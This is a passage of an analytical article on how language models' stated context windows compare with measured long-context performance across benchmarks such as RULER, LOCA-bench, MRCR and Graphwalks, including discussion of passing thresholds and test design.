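The answer key is also unreliable. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check it, the model accepted only about 55% of the question and answer pairs, even under lenient instructions. If many reference answers are wrong, better reading won't raise the score much. The lower number of declined questions with the longer input suggests that length makes invented answers more likely, which would matter to users, but the difference is only three questions.

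### Is filler too artificial?

The documents people upload have headings, a table of contents and a consistent subject, which readers can use to find things. A test that puts one relevant sentence in the middle of 100,000 tokens of random Wikipedia passages lacks this structure. PredicateLongBench's results with grouped decoys suggest that such structure may help models a lot, so a test without it could make long inputs seem harder to read than they are.

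Random filler can also make the task easier than it would be with a real document. Kinderman and colleagues compared random passages with passages that a search had ranked as relevant, and they included the evidence every time. The relevant-looking passages caused more errors than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages. The other pages of a contract or an annual report are more like those search results than random text. So it isn't clear whether experiments with random filler overstate or understate the effect of length on a real document.

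Another limitation is that filler works only for questions with a few pieces of evidence. Adding unrelated essays doesn't change the answer to a question about a needle. But in an aggregation question, such as the one about gaps in a patient's treatment, any added material also has to be checked and may change the answer. For this reason, Kinderman and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results for the two kinds of question separately.

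Adding filler to a text changes its length while keeping the question the same. Without that control, a comparison can't establish whether length has an effect. In LongBench v2, for example, even the human reviewers did worst on the shortest texts, probably because the types of question differed across lengths.

The filler experiments are convincing evidence that extra text can lower accuracy when nothing else changes. Chroma found a decline in all its needle experiments, with models from several companies, and Kinderman and colleagues found one with different questions and filler. The size of these declines is a poor guide to any particular document, because it depends heavily on the wording, the distractors and the arrangement of the text. The closed models in these studies, none newer than GPT-5.5, have since been replaced.

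A good compromise is to use a document's own pages as the filler. Researchers can start with only the pages that contain the evidence, then add neighbouring pages until the model has the complete file. The question and evidence stay fixed, and the added text is what a user would have sent. The near-tie in accuracy that Pottanigari and colleagues found covers only the two ends of this range, on fairly short documents. The same test on reports of several hundred pages would show whether accuracy stays that steady when a document takes up most of a million-token window.

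## Whether stated context windows match measured performance

A filler experiment gives a score for each input length, while a provider states a single number of tokens. To compare the two, researchers reduce the scores to an effective context length, the longest input at which the model still passes. This length depends on the task and the passing score, and changing either can shift it by a factor of ten or more.

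### One curve, several answers

Suppose a model with a million-token window gets these invented scores on some test.

| Tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 96% | 94% | 91% | 87% | 82% | 76% | 71% |

If the passing score is 90%, the model's effective context length is 64,000 tokens, about 6% of its stated window. If the passing score is 70%, the effective length is the full million tokens, and the stated window is accurate. The passing score could also be set at nine-tenths of the model's 96% score on short inputs, or 86.4%, which would give an effective length of 128,000 tokens.

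Chance can also change the result. With 100 questions at each length, a score of 91% at 64,000 tokens has a sampling error of about six points either way. The same model might score 89% on a second run, which would halve its effective length at the 90% mark to 32,000 tokens.

Researchers have not agreed on how accurate a model must be for a context length to count as usable. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) puts the cutoff where a model's reasoning gets worse "in a way that is no longer desirable", which leaves the reader to choose the score. *Needle Threading* (2024) maps accuracy against the length of the input and the position of the needle, the item to be retrieved, and draws a contour beyond which retrieval is unreliable. For a single needle, the effective length is the shortest length on that contour, so it holds wherever the needle is. The paper measures length in characters instead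 of tokens so that models can be compared on the same scale. Most of the models it tested had an effective length far below their stated limit.

### RULER's passing score

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to measure effective context length, tested 17 models at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The benchmark has 13 synthetic tasks. Some are needle tests with several needles or with distractors. In others, the model follows a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2), finds the most common words in a list, or answers SQuAD and HotpotQA questions padded with other passages. *RULER* used 500 examples of each task at each length.

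The passing score is 85.6%, which is what Llama2-7B, a small open-weight model, averaged at 4,000 tokens, its whole context window. It isn't based on the accuracy any particular user needs. The last column below shows the results with a passing score of 80%.

| Model | Stated window | 4,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Effective length at 85.6% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 94.4% | over 128,000 | over 128,000 |
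| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| GLM4 9B | 1,000,000 | 94.7% | 89.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 64,000 | at least 128,000 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 96.9% | 94.1% | 79.8% | 53.7% | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| LWM 7B | 1,000,000 | 82.3% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 65.0% | under 4,000 | 4,000 |

At the published threshold of 85.6%, GPT-4 could use half its context window. It could use all of it if the threshold were 80%, and a quarter if it were 90%. The published usable length is also imprecise because it can only be one of the tested lengths. GPT-4's score falls below 85.6% somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, at roughly 79,000 if the decline between those lengths is linear.

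A more basic problem is that a fixed passing score measures how good a model is at the tasks in general as well as how well it copes with length. LWM's score fell by 17 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while Qwen2's fell by 43, and LWM scored higher at 128,000 tokens. But because LWM started below the passing score, its effective length was under 4,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Qwen2.

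For Gemini 1.5 Pro, "over 128,000" covers only the first 13% of its window. RULER did not test the rest.

Hsieh and colleagues also combined the six scores into two weighted averages, one with weights rising from 1 to 6 as inputs get longer and the other with weights falling from 6 to 1. Qwen2 ranked fourth when short inputs counted most and ninth when long inputs did, while GLM4 moved from sixth to third. A weighted average avoids the sharp cutoff of a passing score, but it only makes sense if the weights roughly match how often someone uses documents of each length.

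On the question-answering tasks alone, the passing score was 49.7%, Llama2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 still met it at its full 128,000 tokens. These tasks are the closest to answering questions about documents, and they gave a more favorable result than all 13 tasks together, but mainly because the passing score was so low. The researchers caution that they could not check how well their synthetic tasks represent real ones.

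### Can a model run out of context at 100 tokens?

*Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025) reports a much larger gap between a model's stated window and its effective length, which the paper calls the "maximum effective context window". Every model fell short of its stated window, by as much as 99%, which would leave a million-token model with 10,000 tokens. Some leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens of input, and most got much worse by 1,000.

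Paulsen tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The data consist of invented records such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons", shuffled for every question. There were four kinds of question:

- how many objects one person has;
- the total number of objects of one type or color;
- the total of all the objects in the data;
- the counts for one type or color, sorted by the owner's name and joined together.

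In all but the first task, longer inputs require more work. A record is about nine tokens long, so 100 tokens hold about 11 records and 1,000 tokens hold about 114. If a model handled each number correctly 99% of the time, it would get the total of 11 numbers right about 90% of the time and the total of 114 numbers right about 32%. Its accuracy would therefore fall sharply within 1,000 tokens even if length itself did no harm.

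Paulsen set out to show that the number of tokens, rather than the number of steps, causes the breakdown, but the design can't separate them because both grow together in those tasks. Models did worse at adding up everything than at picking out one type or color and adding up only that, although the second task has an extra step. Paulsen considers this unexpected and takes it as further evidence that large contexts are ineffective. But the filtered total covers only about a ninth or a fifteenth of the records, so the model has far fewer numbers to add, which points to the number of steps as the cause.

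An input of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, is short for all of these models, so a failure at that length is a failure to do arithmetic or sorting without running code. The result still matters to someone who uploads a table and asks for a total. That person would do better with a system that runs code on the data.

The lookup question is better evidence about length, because the model needs only one record no matter how many others surround it. All the models did best on this question, but Paulsen found that none stayed effective up to its stated window. The test is strict, though, because Paulsen looks for the length up to which accuracy is "near perfect" and the other records are distractors with the same wording. The statistical checks show that accuracy is related to length, which a sample of more than 66,000 answers would reveal even if the effect were small. They don't show where accuracy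 stops being acceptable, so they don't help much in choosing a cutoff.

### Tests at about 128,000 tokens

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, September 2025), a Stanford leaderboard, compares ten models with stated windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens. It limits every input to 128,000 tokens, a length that all ten accept. Mai and Attia counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, so the limit is really 128,000 words, or about 171,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb. That is more than half of the smallest window, about a sixth of a million-token window and less than 2% of the largest.

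The leaderboard has five tasks with 100 questions each:

- SQuAD and HotpotQA questions from RULER, with distractor passages;
- multiple-choice questions about the plot of a novel, and a summary of the plot, both from ∞Bench, whose makers renamed the main characters so that models couldn't answer from memory;
- MRCR, a test with several similar needles.

The leaderboard can rank models at this length, although with 100 questions a score has a sampling error of up to ten points. It can't show a model's effective context length, because that requires scores at several lengths. Mai and Attia also list the long-context results that each maker had already published, but they list none from Amazon for Nova Premier, which has a million-token window.

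*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests models at seven lengths, on work that is harder than retrieval. The model is an agent that uses tools to open files, emails and databases. One task is to collect the details of every final exam from a course website and an inbox and enter them in a spreadsheet. The researchers generate small and large versions of each task, and measure length as the number of tokens an agent would have to read. Each length has 75 samples from 15 tasks, and a program checks whether the final result is right, with no partial credit.

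The table also gives two versions of effective length. The first is the longest context at which a model scores at least 50%, and the second is the longest at which it scores at least half of what it scored at 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Stated window | 8,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | Passes 50% up to | Keeps half its score up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% | 64,000 | 64,000 |
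| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 16,000 | 96,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 32,000 | 64,000 |

The model with the largest window had the shortest effective length on the 50% measure, and on neither measure did the order of the models follow their stated windows. Gemini 3 Flash used 1.5% of its window by one measure and 9% by the other. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 tie at 64,000 tokens on the 50% measure, although their curves are very different. Opus 4.5 did far better on short tasks, while GPT-5.2 kept more of its score as they grew. At 128,000 tokens the difference between them is within the noise. (The average of 68.1% that Zeng and colleagues give for Opus 4.5 leaves out its score at 256,000. With that score included, the average is 60.5%, still ahead of GPT-5.2's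 51.2%.)

These scores fall for several reasons besides difficulty reading long text. A larger version of the exam task has the same instructions but more courses, so there are more rows to get right, as in Paulsen's sums. Zeng and colleagues found that models also explored too little. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls and the amount of text retrieved stopped growing, so part of the material probably never reached the model. Models also forgot earlier instructions or altered details while copying them. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have the two smallest windows in the table. When their windows were full, the setup cut off the earliest material, and the models had to open the same files again.

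Models did substantially better, recovering some of the loss, when they could write programs that called the tools and processed the output, because less text had to pass through the context window. LOCA-bench is therefore a reasonable guide to how well an agent handles many files, but a poor guide to how well a model answers one question about a PDF already in its window.

### Scores near a million tokens

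Most published results near the full context window come from the model makers, and many of these results use MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). The test is a long, synthetic conversation in which a user asks for many short texts and repeats some requests, such as one for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to reproduce a specific text, such as the second poem about tapirs, with a random string of characters in front. In the 8-needle version, the user makes the same request eight times. The model can't find the right poem by matching words alone, because all eight match the question equally well.

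If the random string is missing, the answer scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the answer with the right poem:

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

The published score is the average similarity, so 78% does not mean 78% of the answers were right. A copy of the wrong poem can earn some credit for the words and letters it shares with the right one.

OpenAI reports the following results on the 8-needle version for two of its models.

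| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

With a passing score of 85%, GPT-5.6 Sol would have an effective length of about 512,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra would pass at every length tested. The scores are averages over wide ranges of input length, so they don't show how a model performs at the end of its window. OpenAI also reports the best score across reasoning settings, so a user who chooses a lower setting may get a worse result.

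The programmer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the long-standing problems with long inputs. That is a reasonable reading of the MRCR figures, but it isn't based on a new test.

MRCR scores were much lower a year earlier. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) copies two scores for Gemini 3 Pro from Google's comparison table, 77.0% and 26.3%, but omits the context lengths. An earlier Google model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, gives a cumulative score up to 128,000 tokens and a separate score at exactly one million. If Google used the same lengths again, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0% on average up to 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at one million. Two other models in the row are marked "not supported" instead of having a second score, which fits that reading.

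A cumulative score includes the short, easy inputs, so it will usually be higher than a score at a single long length. On RULER, GPT-4 averaged 91.6% over all six lengths but scored 81.2% at 128,000 tokens. Comparing the two Gemini figures therefore exaggerates the fall between 128,000 tokens and a million, although 26.3% is still low.

A short window can also hide a decline in performance. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.2's MRCR curve stopped at 256,000 tokens because its window ended there, and the drop beyond that length appeared only with GPT-5.4, which accepts a million tokens. Zeng and colleagues give GPT-5.2 a window of 400,000, so the limit may depend on the service used. A model that scores well throughout a small window isn't necessarily better at long inputs than one that starts to fail partway through a larger window.

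Agentpedia reproduces Claude's results on Graphwalks, the test in which a model follows links through a network, from the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the "parents" task, the model has to list everything that links directly to one point. In the breadth-first search task, it starts at a point and follows links outward for a number of steps, so each step depends on the one before.

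| Model | Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | Breadth-first search, 1,000,000 | Parents, 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | not compared |

At a million tokens, Mythos 5's scores on the two tasks differ by 18 points, which is the clearest evidence that the task matters as much as the length. With a passing score of 90%, the model's effective length is the full window for one task and between 256,000 and a million tokens for the other. Length probably accounts for only part of the drop in the breadth-first search, since the network grows too.

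### Stated windows beside measured scores

The next table brings together the longest or most relevant result for each model.

| Model | Stated window | Task | Length tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 128,000 | RULER, 13 tasks | 128,000 | 81.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 1,000,000 | RULER, 13 tasks | 128,000 | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,000,000 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | probably 1,000,000 | 26.3% |
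| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | LOCA-bench | 128,000 | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | LOCA-bench | 128,000 | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | LOCA-bench | 128,000 | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000,000 | MRCR v2 | 1,000,000 | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,000,000 | Graphwalks, breadth-first | 1,000,000 | 68.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,000,000 | Graphwalks, breadth-first | 1,000,000 | 79.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,000,000 | Graphwalks, parents | 1,000,000 | 97.5% |
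| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512,000 to 1,000,000 | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | | | none confirmed near the full window |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,000,000 | | | none confirmed near the full window |

Like the last two models, GPT-6.2 Astra is missing scores, because OpenAI's MRCR figures are for its predecessor. Someone may still have run such a test. Google DeepMind has published a model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and its card for a smaller model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), lists long-context performance among its evaluations. Independent tests of the newest models tend to use much less than the full context window. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* gives the model a million-token window and includes AA-LCR among the tests behind its index, but that benchmark's document sets fill only about a tenth of the window.

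### Which comparisons hold

Comparisons within one test are the safest. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same MRCR ranges, and Astra scored more than 20 points higher beyond 512,000 tokens. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both lose accuracy on Graphwalks between 256,000 and a million tokens. All the models in LOCA-bench did much worse on large versions of the tasks than on small ones.

Scores from different companies are harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on MRCR v2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, but OpenAI's figure averages results from 512,000 tokens upwards, while Anthropic's is for a million tokens. Each company tested its own model, and Opus 4.6 is several releases old. OpenAI's table leaves the cells for Claude and Gemini blank, so it can't be used to rank the three companies at this length.

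There is good evidence that retrieval has improved since 2024. GPT-4 could not accept 256,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on MRCR between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, with eight needles that all match the question. For simple retrieval, the stated windows of the best current models are therefore much closer to measured performance than those of the models in RULER were. However, OpenAI has published the MRCR data, and developers can generate or collect similar conversations for training, so better scores on this familiar format may overstate the improvement on other material. Chroma's experiments and NoLiMa showed that question wording and distractors can change results substantially.

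The low LOCA-bench scores are weaker evidence than they seem that models still lose accuracy early on tasks that combine many passages. LOCA-bench tested models from 2025, while the best MRCR scores come from 2026 models, so the difference could be due to the task or to a year of progress. Graphwalks avoids this problem by testing one model on two tasks, and the model scores lower on the multi-step task, at 79.4%. That is a moderate loss at a million tokens, and much smaller than Gemini 3 Flash's drop to 21% at 128,000 tokens.

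All the scores in these tables for inputs above 256,000 tokens come from synthetic conversations or lists of links. The annual report from the earlier sections has 149,000 tokens of text, well within the range where GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 score highly on such material. But a question about the report might depend on a footnote, a table and two notes to the accounts that use different words for the same thing, and neither MRCR nor Graphwalks includes a question like that.
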